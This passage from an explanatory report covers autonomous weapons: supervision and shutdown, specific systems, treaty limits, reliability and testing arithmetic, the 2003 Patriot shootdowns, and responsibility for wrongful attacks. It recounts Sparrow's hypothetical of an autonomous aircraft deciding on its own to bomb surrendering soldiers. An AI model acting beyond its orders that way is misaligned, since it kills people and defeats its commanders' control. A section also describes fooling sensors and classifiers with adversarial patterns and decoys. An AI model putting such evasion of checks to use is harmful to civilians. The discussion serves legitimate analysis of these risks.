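At sea or in the air, a military can declare an exclusion zone, warn civilian traffic and patrol the edges. On land it can put up fences and signs or broadcast warnings. Militaries already do this around sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and autonomous air defences.

Boulanin and colleagues distinguish between being able to predict, observe and control what happens in an area. A commander with a surveillance drone may see a valley clearly but be unable to stop a family from walking into it, while one who controls the only gate to a fenced site may see little of what happens inside. Using a weapon without supervision requires more than one of these abilities, and an enemy will try to interfere with all of them.

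Exclusion zones mostly fail in towns, because people have too many reasons to be there and too many ways to get in. They also don't change the legal duties, so a fishing boat that strays into a declared zone is still a civilian object.

### Supervision and shutting down

A human supervisor is the only one of these safeguards that can respond to something nobody foresaw. Good supervision takes more people than one might expect. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula from two robotics researchers, Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

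people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1

The extra person is a safety officer. Three robots with one weapon each would therefore need seven people, the kind of expense that Canning wanted to avoid. The formula may be too demanding for some weapons, but one operator cannot watch the targets, the surroundings and the machine's condition at once.

Supervision also depends on the radio link. The delay between an operator's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes, and jamming can cut the operator off. Boulanin and colleagues therefore recommend a fail-safe mechanism and stricter limits on targets wherever the enemy might interfere.

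They partly agree with Canning about when an army can do without a supervisor. For weapons that attack objects, the other limits may be enough, but only in narrow circumstances. They think weapons that attack people probably always need supervision or full remote control, because a fighter can surrender at any moment.

A weapon with nobody to stop it needs a built-in way to destroy or disable itself. A self-destruct mechanism blows the weapon up when a timer expires or, if the weapon is mobile, when it leaves its set area. Self-neutralisation makes the weapon inoperable without an explosion. Self-deactivation happens when an essential part, usually a battery, runs out. This is a good backup because it still works if the timer or the self-destruct charge fails, but the explosive remains and somebody still has to clear it.

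### Guns on ships and launchers on tanks

Phalanx, a 20-millimetre gun, is the U.S. Navy's last defence against missiles that have got past a ship's other weapons. It carries out every step from search to firing automatically, then checks whether it has destroyed the target, according to a Navy description quoted by Saxon (2016) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*. It engages when its radar tracks a fast object heading towards the ship. It is limited by its short range, the type of target it engages, its fixed position on a ship, and a crew who can stop it. At least thirty countries had similar supervised defensive weapons by 2015, according to a count that Saxon cites.

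The main danger is to friendly aircraft. Phalanx can engage aircraft as well as missiles, so a friendly plane on the wrong course may fit the target profile. The crew can intervene, but a missile at five times the speed of sound covers about a mile every second, and the gun is designed for attacks that leave people too little time to respond. Longer-range defences have the same weakness. Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

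An active protection system does a similar job for a tank. Its sensors detect an incoming rocket or anti-tank missile, its computer works out whether it will hit, and a launcher fires a projectile or a burst of fragments to destroy it a short distance away. The target type is extremely narrow, since very few civilian objects fly at a tank that fast. Crews can suspend the system, but normally only before an attack begins.

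The surroundings provide almost no protection here, because the tank may be driving through a crowded town. Fragments from the interception can hit soldiers or civilians walking beside the tank. A narrow target profile makes the system unlikely to target civilians, but it doesn't protect bystanders near a real target.

### The Harpy

The Harpy, the Israeli loitering munition that Sharkey used as an example, has much looser limits. A radar signal triggers it. In the brochure *HARPY* (2025), its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls it "fully autonomous" and says it searches for, identifies, attacks and destroys enemy radars. According to Saxon, the last human decision is to launch it.

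The company described it differently in 2015, when it told Saxon that there was "always a man-in-the-loop" when its systems acquired targets and that current systems had no loitering mode. But its advertising described a weapon that loitered for hours and attacked radars autonomously. The 2025 brochure is closer to the advertising than to that reply.

People set the area, loitering time and target category before launching these weapons, according to the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017), which summarised a SIPRI survey. HARPY missions can last up to nine hours, according to Palladyne AI's sales page *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*. In that time an enemy crew could drive a mobile radar from an empty hillside into a town, and its signal would stay the same. A commander can reduce the risk of a strike in the town by setting a much shorter mission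 than the fuel allows.

The Mini Harpy, a newer version, also loosens the restriction on targets. It has cameras as well as a radar seeker, and IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises "automatic search and engagement of both stationary and moving targets of all types". A civilian is unlikely to transmit the signal of an air-defence radar by accident. With a camera, much more depends on what the user programs the weapon to look for, which could include ordinary lorries.

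### Anti-armour munitions with sensors

The American CBU-105 is a bomb that guides itself to a group of vehicles and releases 40 small warheads called skeets. Each skeet uses laser and infrared sensors to find an armoured vehicle below and fires at it. American forces used the bomb in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with what Work calls "devastating effect".

The bomb's skeets search only as they fall, and only within an area of roughly 460 by 150 metres, about ten football pitches. A person also chooses which group of vehicles to attack, so the Pentagon classes the bomb as semi-autonomous.

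The remaining danger is to civilian vehicles mixed in with military ones. Article 36 warns that a weapon triggered by the heat of vehicle engines in general could cause great harm in such settings. The CBU-105's sensors are more selective than that, but a falling sensor has very little time, which makes it hard to distinguish a hot bus from the tanks on either side. Any of the 40 skeets could also malfunction, and one that neither fires nor destroys itself leaves an explosive on the ground.

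### What armies do now

Most of these examples fit the ICRC's 2025 account of military practice, in which militaries aim autonomous weapons mainly at military objects, supervise nearly all of them, keep many fixed in place, and sometimes put up barriers to exclude civilians. These limits arose without a treaty on autonomous weapons. Militaries probably adopted many of them for their own reasons, since a ship's gun that fires at friendly aircraft endangers its own side.

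The ICRC does not think current practice is safe enough. A bystander can still trigger a strike, and any autonomous weapon is less reliable in war than in peacetime, because the enemy may hack it or feed it false signals. It can also interact with other weapons in ways nobody tested.

The organisation also sees the limits weakening as armies invest in swarms, use AI for targeting and buy more offensive weapons such as loitering munitions. The Mini Harpy, for example, can attack the wider range of targets that worries the organisation. Some weapons are already exceptions to the pattern. Saxon lists weapons on the South Korean and Israeli borders that can detect approaching people with sensors and respond with lethal force. These weapons are strictly limited in where they operate, but they can still target people, the most sensitive type of target.

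### Limits that treaties already set

States have written numerical limits of this kind into law three times.

| Treaty | Weapon | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention VIII (1907) | Unanchored contact mines at sea | Harmless within one hour after the layer loses control of them |
| | Anchored contact mines | Harmless as soon as they break loose |
| | Torpedoes | Harmless once they have missed |
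| Amended Protocol II (1996) | Anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery | At least 90% self-destruct within 30 days; no more than 1 in 1,000 still works after 120 days |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Munitions exempt from the ban | Fewer than ten submunitions, each over 4 kilograms and designed to engage a single target object, with electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation |

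The 1907 rules mostly concern mines and torpedoes that have gone astray. They set no fixed expiry date for an anchored mine that stays in place, and governments promised only to do their utmost to make mines harmless after a limited time. The convention also forbids laying mines off an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of stopping merchant ships. This ban is easy to evade because a navy can nearly always name a second purpose.

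The 1996 protocol is more exact. If an army scatters 10,000 anti-personnel mines from the air, up to 1,000 may remain intact after the first month, but self-deactivation must ensure that no more than ten still work by day 120. Soldiers who lay such mines by hand may use ones that never switch off if they fence, mark and guard the minefield. The rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines is much weaker. It requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with a backup, only "to the extent feasible", and sets no deadline.

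The cluster munitions treaty combines more of the limits than the other two. It restricts the number of attacks, the type of target and how long an unexploded submunition stays dangerous. The CBU-105 does not meet these limits because it carries 40 skeets. The German SMArt 155, an artillery shell with two sensor-fuzed submunitions, does. But the treaty does not require the submunition to distinguish a military vehicle from a civilian one, so the gunner still has to choose a place where that distinction will not matter.

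### Landmines

Landmines show what happens when a weapon lacks the right restrictions. A mine is very restricted in some respects, since it stays in one place, reaches only a few metres and explodes once. Its sensor is also reliable, and a pressure plate that goes off under a farmer has worked as designed. But almost anyone who steps on an anti-personnel mine fits its profile, and the mine can remain active for decades. In the formula, *A* is tiny but *p* is close to 1, and thirty years is more than 260,000 hours. Armies multiply the result by laying mines in enormous numbers, often without recording where.

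Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). At least 84% of them were civilians, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Children have made up 36% of the civilian casualties whose age is known since 1999, according to a count reported in The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Clearance takes so long that Croatia, whose war ended in 1995, finished clearing its last known minefields only this year.

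States tried restricting anti-personnel mines before banning them. A 1980 protocol proved too weak, and states tightened it in 1996. A year later, most governments decided that fences, guards and timers would not protect civilians well enough and agreed to ban the mines altogether. This is the best historical evidence against relying on restrictions, especially those that depend on soldiers staying to enforce them, since fences fall down and guards leave when the front moves. A munition that can fly for only fifteen minutes needs no guard afterwards, although a dud on the ground may still be dangerous.

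Some governments now think they gave up too much. Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they would leave the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban*, 2025). Each had to wait six months, so the last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect in February 2026. All five cited the threat to their security after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. No humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). Ukraine has tried to "suspend" the treaty while it fights, which is unlawful according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the campaign to ban mines.

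The five countries that left are still parties to the 1996 protocol. If they lay anti-personnel mines along their borders, they must either use mines that meet its 30-day and 120-day limits or keep the minefields fenced, marked and guarded. Fences and guards are easier to maintain on a quiet border than in a war, when a retreating army may have to leave its minefields behind.

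## How reliable is each design, and can that be shown before use?

How often an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target depends on both how good its sensor is and how many civilians are nearby. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much restrictions and compliance software can each achieve.

### A good detector on a busy road

Suppose a munition has a detector that flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. It searches a district with 10 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones. On average it will flag 9.5 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so slightly more than half of the vehicles it would attack are civilian. If the district had the same 10 military vehicles but only 10 civilian ones, the detector would wrongly flag an average of 0.1 civilian vehicles.

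| | 1,000 civilian vehicles | 10 civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 10 | 0.1 |
| Civilian share of all flagged vehicles | 51% | 1% |

In general, if there are *M* military and *C* civilian vehicles, and the detector flags a fraction *d* of the military ones and *f* of the civilian ones, the civilian share is

*f* × *C* / (*d* × *M* + *f* × *C*).

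The detector is identical in both districts. To match the quieter district's result in the busy one by engineering alone, its makers would have to reduce the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.01% without missing more military vehicles. The commander can get the same effect by choosing a quieter place, if the enemy is there.

### Adding a checker

Compliance software that examines every flagged vehicle and catches 80% of the false flags would reduce the 10 false flags in the busy district to 2, if its mistakes are independent of the detector's. If it also never blocks an attack on a real target, the civilian share would drop from 51% to 17%, which is still much higher than in the quiet district without the software.

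But the two programs will often use the same camera. Suppose heat haze causes 8 of the 10 false flags by blurring the picture until a farm lorry looks like a troop carrier. The checker works from the same blurred picture and passes all 8. It catches 80% of the other 2, which leaves 8.4 false flags on average instead of 2.

Engineers call these correlated errors. If a fraction *s* of the false flags have a cause that defeats both programs, and the checker catches a fraction *c* of the rest, the fraction that gets through is

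*s* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *c*).

If *s* is 0.8, 8 of the 10 mistakes would get through even if the checker caught the other two. Better legal rules can't help with those eight, because the checker would be applying them to a lorry that both programs mistake for a troop carrier.

The checker needs information from a source other than the camera picture. A second kind of sensor, such as a laser, would help, although thick dust can block both. Neither a stored map of hospitals nor a timer depends on the picture.

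Correlated errors can also make a checker look better in tests than it is. If engineers test it on random mistakes, they may find that it catches 80% of them and multiply that figure by the detector's score. They need to test it on the detector's own false flags, in the conditions that caused them.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Both kinds of problem appeared in the U.S. Army's Patriot air-defence system during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. At least eight of those engagements succeeded. But Patriot also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. In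 a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

Two of the eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on air-defence systems for more than 35 years. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile, so the two shootdowns amount to about one in 20,500 flights, a rate that would look excellent in a test report. As in the invented district, a very low error rate produced a high share of wrongful attacks because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered targets.

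The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several safeguards failed:

- The software's criteria covered many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and were so broad that a descending jet met them. The British board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.
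- The battery sent the aircraft an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

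The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

So people did approve this attack. U.S. Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Those rules allowed them to shoot at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. But the crew had the facts wrong, and compliance software can likewise apply a sound rule to a false label. The design also counted the missing reply as evidence that the object was hostile, although a broken transponder would not reply either.

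### A second look that failed

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had Patriot batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Hawley explains how this safeguard failed in April. Radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it.

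The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement is weak confirmation if the same interference misled all three groups.

The Defense Science Board blamed the shootdowns partly on a friend-or-foe system that had performed badly in many earlier exercises and partly on poor data-sharing between air-defence systems. It also thought Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control.

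Hawley is less confident that operators can provide a dependable check. After the war an Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are bad at staying alert for so long and need time in an emergency to work out what is going on. He thinks that with a badly trained crew, Patriot is in effect fully automatic even when someone is at the controls.

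People can make the same mistake without an automatic mode. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, destroying one, whose two crew members ejected, and narrowly missing the other. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that Navy investigators attributed the mistake partly to a false belief that the ship's data link and friend-or-foe system were working, although both had been failing for weeks.

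These cases weaken the assumption that a human check is independent of the machine. If the operator's only information comes from the machine's display, a wrong label there will probably mislead both the operator and the machine. The cases don't show whether people or software make more mistakes, because nobody has compared them on the same flights.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose engineers run *n* trials of a weapon and see no false engagements. If the true failure rate is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through all of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

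(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

If no failures occur in *n* trials and *n* is large, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, *p*, is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1%. After 3,000, the bound falls to 0.1%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

The number of trials needed rises quickly as mistakes become rarer. In 2003, Patriot's rate was one wrongful shootdown per 20,500 friendly flights. To show that an air-defence system is no worse than that, testers would need about 61,500 trials without a wrongful shootdown, one and a half times the number of sorties the coalition flew in the whole campaign.

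The invented munition shows why a restricted weapon is easier to test. In the quiet district, a false-flag rate of 1% was good enough, and 300 civilian vehicles without a false flag would be decent evidence that the rate is no higher than that. In the busy district, the detector needed a rate of 0.01% to do equally well, which would take 30,000 civilian vehicles without a false flag. (A detector whose true rate was exactly at the limit would usually fail either test, so its makers would want a better one.)

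The bound also holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Driving one lorry past the same camera 3,000 times does not test 3,000 independent cases. If a weapon must work in five kinds of weather, at four times of day, in ten kinds of landscape and around twenty types of civilian vehicle, there are 4,000 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would require 1.2 million trials. If the commander may use it only over one kind of desert, in daylight and clear weather, only the twenty vehicle types still vary, and 6,000 trials would cover them.

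Engineers rarely test every combination of conditions. They assume, for example, that a detector that works at noon and at dusk also works in mid-afternoon, which is usually sensible. The assumption is riskier with a trained recognition system, which may rely on some feature of the pictures that its makers never noticed.

Patriot is an example of software being moved to new conditions. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A computer could reasonably run the battle there because there was little else to hit. Patriot works much lower down, among ordinary aircraft, where targets are much easier to misidentify.

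Scripted tests can hide this sort of problem. Hawley reported in 2017 that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of Patriot's newer software, especially when events departed from the script and operators faced something unfamiliar. Unfamiliar situations are probably more common in war than in tests.

Simulation is a cheap way to run millions of trials, but the results apply only to the simulated world. If simulated haze blurs a lorry less than real haze does, a million error-free runs will not reveal the eight false flags in the earlier example. Simulation seems most useful for finding failures that engineers can then try to reproduce outdoors.

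### Objects made to fool a sensor

The 3/*n* rule assumes that difficult conditions turn up by chance, but an enemy will look for them and create them on purpose.

Image classifiers can misidentify objects that a person would recognise immediately. In 2017 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a toy turtle with a pattern on its shell that made a classifier label it a rifle from most angles. Other researchers put a few stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign.

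Fooling a weapon in the field this way would be harder. The people who made the turtle had access to the classifier and could calculate which pattern would fool it, while an enemy may not know what software a munition uses. The pattern would also have to work at a distance, under mud and in bad light. But an enemy could learn a lot from a captured munition. Once a pattern worked, the enemy could put it on every vehicle in its army, and a failure that occurred once in 10,000 random trials could then happen nearly every time.

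Training a classifier on altered pictures makes it harder to fool with similar alterations, but developers cannot conclude that no other alteration would fool it. A checker that uses the same camera may not help, since a pattern that fools the classifier may well fool the checker too.

Simpler sensors can be fooled by less sophisticated tricks. Armies have long used inflatable tanks and false radar transmitters, and a munition that homes in on a radar signal has no obvious way to distinguish a real air-defence radar from a cheap imitation on the roof of a block of flats. Most deception is meant to protect military equipment, so the usual result is a wasted munition. It endangers civilians when the decoy is near them or makes a civilian object match the target profile. Restricting the weapon to a place without civilians limits this harm even if the trick works, whereas compliance software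 has to detect the trick, or at least the people near the decoy.

### What a proof can guarantee

Engineers can prove some properties of software instead of estimating them from trials. In formal verification, they describe a program and its surroundings mathematically and show that the program can never break a stated rule. In one method, called model checking, a computer works through the possible states of that model.

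*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes how researchers used model checking to prove a property of an autonomous aircraft's planning software. The software would choose a plan that violated none of its ethical rules or, if every available plan violated some, the plan that violated the fewest. A proof like this covers every case in the model, including rare ones that a test might miss.

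It can also catch mistakes that are easy to make and hard to spot. Nallur describes a humanoid robot that two researchers programmed with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids harming people. The robot predicted the results of its actions and gave a large negative score to any that broke a law. One typing error in the scores could have reversed its priorities.

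Engineers might prove that Arkin's governor keeps the weapon blocked whenever the software's list of facts includes "target is near a medical facility" and the rule about hospitals is switched on. Such a proof could not show that the statement will be on the list whenever the target really is near a medical facility, because that depends on the map, the camera and the recognition system. The prototype's designers assumed accurate recognition, and a proof of its logic would need the same assumption.

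Nallur also objects that the aircraft proof assumed that the designers had foreseen the situation and that only one plan could apply, which is unrealistic in a changing environment. An earlier attempt to build a governor from formal logic had a related problem, because even simple contradictions between rules and situations made it hard to guarantee what the governor would do.

Proofs suit a restricted weapon better, because its limits are easier to state. Engineers could try to prove that the munition disarms after fifteen minutes, or as soon as its measured position is outside the boundary. Such a proof would not protect the family's van in the earlier road example. It also assumes that the clock and the position receiver work, and an enemy may transmit false position signals. But a clock is much easier to test than software that recognises civilians.

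### Trying to score a weapon's ethics

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, wants to find out whether anyone can measure how well an autonomous weapon follows the law and military ethics. Its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), describes a programme that pays for benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests with a method for scoring the results. The programme doesn't build weapons or the software that controls them.

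The contractors first create a simulated scenario, such as an attack on a ground target with civilians beside it, and generate many variations of it as cameras, lasers and radars would record them. They run existing targeting software through these variations. The testers record what the software decides and the steps that led to the decision, such as whether it checked the no-strike list or evaluated a different target. They extract this information at points in the software that DARPA calls "test ports". The software gets a score on each of the Pentagon's five principles for AI, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

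DARPA planned two phases of a year each and set numerical targets for the benchmarks:

| Measure | What it means | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of scenarios that the benchmark can score accurately | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of trials in which it gives the correct level despite small changes | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How few inputs it needs while keeping 90% of the first phase's coverage | None | Not yet set |

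These targets apply to the benchmark, not the weapon. A benchmark that just met the final repeatability target could still give the wrong level in one trial out of twenty. DARPA defines repeatability by how often the benchmark gives the correct level, but its worked example counts how often it gives the same score. By the example's method, a benchmark could meet the target while giving the same wrong score in every trial.

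ASIMOV is more seriously limited as a guide to how often a weapon will hit civilians, because it aims, according to DARPA, to measure how weapons reason about difficult attacks rather than how well they detect, recognise and classify objects. Separating the two makes sense for research, since testers can't judge the reasoning if recognition errors keep interfering. But Patriot's mistakes in 2003 began with wrong facts, and a weapon could score highly for reasoning and still mistake a Tornado for a missile. DARPA does plan to compare the simulated scenes with real sensor data in the second phase, and to include harder cases such as enemy deception.

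In December 2024, DARPA announced seven contractors for the programme, including the defence company Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

### Arkin's readiness levels

*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* proposes autonomous readiness levels, similar in spirit to the scales engineers use to rate how close a technology is to working in practice. Arkin developed this DARPA-funded scheme with Alan Wagner of Penn State University and two Lockheed Martin researchers, Leete Skinner and Mark Hoffman.

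The weapon gets a number for each of the Pentagon's five principles. A 0 means the proposed use is illegal, and a 1 means it meets the minimum legal standard, as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers represent percentage improvements over that minimum. An optional letter shows that the weapon exceeds legal requirements in some way. For example, an A stands for "double intention", which means deliberately trying to reduce civilian harm further than the law requires, even if that somewhat hinders the mission. A weapon might score 2A for responsibility and 1 for reliability.

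To produce the scores, the evaluators first rate how ethically difficult the mission is and how capable the weapon is likely to be, based on its design and testing records. They then simulate many variations of the mission and rate what the weapon does. The results feed into a diagram that breaks the claim that the weapon acts ethically into smaller and smaller claims, until evidence can support each one directly. The example mission, taken from Arkin's earlier work, involves the convoy beside a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi.

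The score applies to a weapon on a particular mission, so a good result in the desert would not automatically count in a town. Breaking a vague claim into small ones also lets a lawyer or engineer see which evidence is missing.

The numbers above 1 are harder to interpret, because it isn't clear what "20% better than legally compliant" means. A commander might also assume that a 3 on one principle makes up for a 1 on another. And a high average can hide a terrible result that the commander needs to know about, such as a weapon bombing a hospital in one variation of the mission after behaving perfectly in 999 others.

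Someone also has to decide how to weigh values against each other. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) suggests that software could derive these weights automatically. An autonomous weapon might simulate an attack with different levels of proportionality and of protection for its own side, work out the weights and decide whether to fire. That would avoid fixing the weights in advance, but it would not solve Sharkey's hard problem of deciding whether a target is worth the deaths.

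There is little evidence so far that any of this works. DARPA's *ASIMOV* page lists no results, and Arkin and colleagues describe planned simulations but report no outcomes. CoVar, another contractor, says its GEARS software, developed under the programme, lets users design scenarios and examine the dilemmas in them. DARPA also funded *REBAR* (Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness, 2026). If the programme's two one-year phases began around the time of the December 2024 announcement, they should be ending about now. Even a finished benchmark would need to be tested to see whether weapons with higher scores make fewer wrongful attacks outside the simulator.

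### Reliable for whom, and where?

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an essay in the journal *Ethics and Armed Forces*, responds to the claim that autonomous weapons are too unreliable to be lawful. It argues that no weapon has a single level of reliability, so people should ask whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task and user.

A rifle's reliability depends on where it is used and who uses it. It may almost never jam in a laboratory, jam occasionally in a forest and often in a sandy desert. A marine who regularly clears the sand out will have fewer problems than a beginner with the same rifle. Autonomous weapons similarly depend on a team, including people who maintain the machine, fix its software and know how to respond to jamming. The essay therefore proposes comparing people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones, instead of comparing a machine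 with a person.

The essay also distinguishes unreliable weapons from weapons that "predictably misbehave". An anti-radiation missile generally locks on to the strongest radio source in its field of view and cannot distinguish military sources from civilian ones. If someone fires it into an area with civilian transmitters and it destroys one, it has worked as designed. According to the essay, the person who fired it there was negligent.

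The invented detector supports the main argument, since about half the vehicles it flagged were civilian in one district and 1% in the other. But the argument makes approval harder as well as easier. If reliability depends on the setting and the user, good results from expert testers in one place are weak evidence of how reliable the weapon will be for ordinary soldiers in another, and an army that wants to use it in ten settings needs evidence from each of them.

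Blaming the user is also fair only when the user can know what to avoid. Any crew can follow an instruction not to fire a weapon where there are civilian transmitters. But it may be impossible to write such an instruction for a trained recognition system that fails on an unexpected combination of shadow and paint. The essay points out that combat dogs are opaque too, yet can be highly reliable. But a handler gets to know a dog over months, while a software update can change a weapon's behavior so much that its user has to learn it again.

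The user's skill matters mostly before launch. A marine can clear a jammed rifle, but the crew of a munition with no radio link cannot intervene after launch.

Hawley argues that crews should learn from experience when to trust an automated weapon, and should practise on difficult cases. Before 2003 the Army gave Patriot crews rote drills instead. It later added training on incidents like the shootdowns, but in 2017 he still found that operators moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. That turnover may make a weapon unsafe if only experts can use it safely.

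*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) turns this kind of concern into a checklist of 565 questions about risk for weapon designers and commanders to answer. The questions were collected from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. One group concerns whether the tests represented the depth and complexity of the place where the weapon will operate. Another concerns whether a mission will last so long, or cover so much ground, that the assessments made beforehand stop being valid. A munition that has passed 3,000 trials in open desert is operating in conditions its testers examined as long as it has to stay there, but if it can fly on into a town, those trials are very weak evidence of what it will do there.

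## Who answers for a wrongful attack under each design?

Testing can make wrongful attacks rarer but can't rule them out, so an army that uses autonomous weapons will sometimes have to explain why one killed the wrong people. When a soldier shoots a civilian, investigators can ask what the soldier saw and meant to do. A weapon has no intentions to investigate, and the people who built and launched it may never have seen the target. Some philosophers think this can leave nobody who can fairly be blamed. They call this problem the responsibility gap, a term from a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias about machines that learn.

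### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) made the best-known argument that autonomous weapons create a gap in responsibility. He starts from the principle that a war is just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He writes that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why.

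Sparrow imagines an intelligent aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft knew that they wanted to surrender, and perhaps calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, but Sparrow thinks nobody could fairly be tried for the aircraft's attack.

If an autonomous aircraft attacks the wrong target, its programmers are to blame only if they were negligent. They may have warned the army that this could happen, and if the aircraft learns from experience, they could neither predict nor control what it chose. Sparrow compares them to parents, who aren't responsible for what their grown-up children do. The commander's order didn't determine what the aircraft did either. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer. If it could suffer as people do, it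 would matter morally as much as a soldier, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would save nobody. It would be unfair for the army to punish the commander anyway, but it would also be unfair to the people killed if no one were punished.

Sparrow's argument is about machines that form their own goals, and neither the ethical governor nor a restricted weapon comes close to doing that. He compares using a weapon that is merely unpredictable to firing long-range artillery. The officer accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place and answers for the deaths if they do. A weaker version of the problem applies to weapons with trained recognition systems, because their users may be unable to predict which mistakes the weapons will make.

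### Can someone always answer?

Sparrow compares his aircraft to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to answer for them. Simpson and Müller (2015) think the comparison undermines his argument, as they explain in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the killings the children carried out. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is at least negligent, and so is giving a machine a task it can't do properly.

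Simpson and Müller divide responsibility for autonomous weapons much as societies divide it for bridges. Public authorities decide how reliable the weapon must be, engineers build it to that standard, and commanders use it only in the conditions it was built for. Anyone who fails to do their part is to blame for the deaths that result. Even if everyone does their part, some deaths may be nobody's fault, as when a once-in-300-years flood destroys a well-built bridge.

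They accept such deaths only if the weapon puts enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and if that risk is as low as the technology allows. The first condition is hard to check because nobody has a good figure for how often soldiers unlawfully kill civilians.

Whichever design a state uses, Additional Protocol I also makes it responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations. A bereaved family therefore doesn't have to prove which programmer or officer made the mistake. But an honest mistake may not count as a violation, and compensation paid by the state doesn't punish any individual.

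Another reply, from Champagne and Tonkens in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, is "blank check" responsibility, in which a sufficiently senior person agrees beforehand to answer for whatever the weapon does. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, because the person volunteered. But it could also produce a scapegoat, such as a general punished for a programming error while the people who made it keep their jobs.

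In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke proposes instead to share responsibility through the chain of command. That seems fairer if investigators can work out what each person controlled, which is much easier with one design than with the other.

### A strike on a school bus

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition after enemy troop carriers, and it hits a school bus and kills eleven children.

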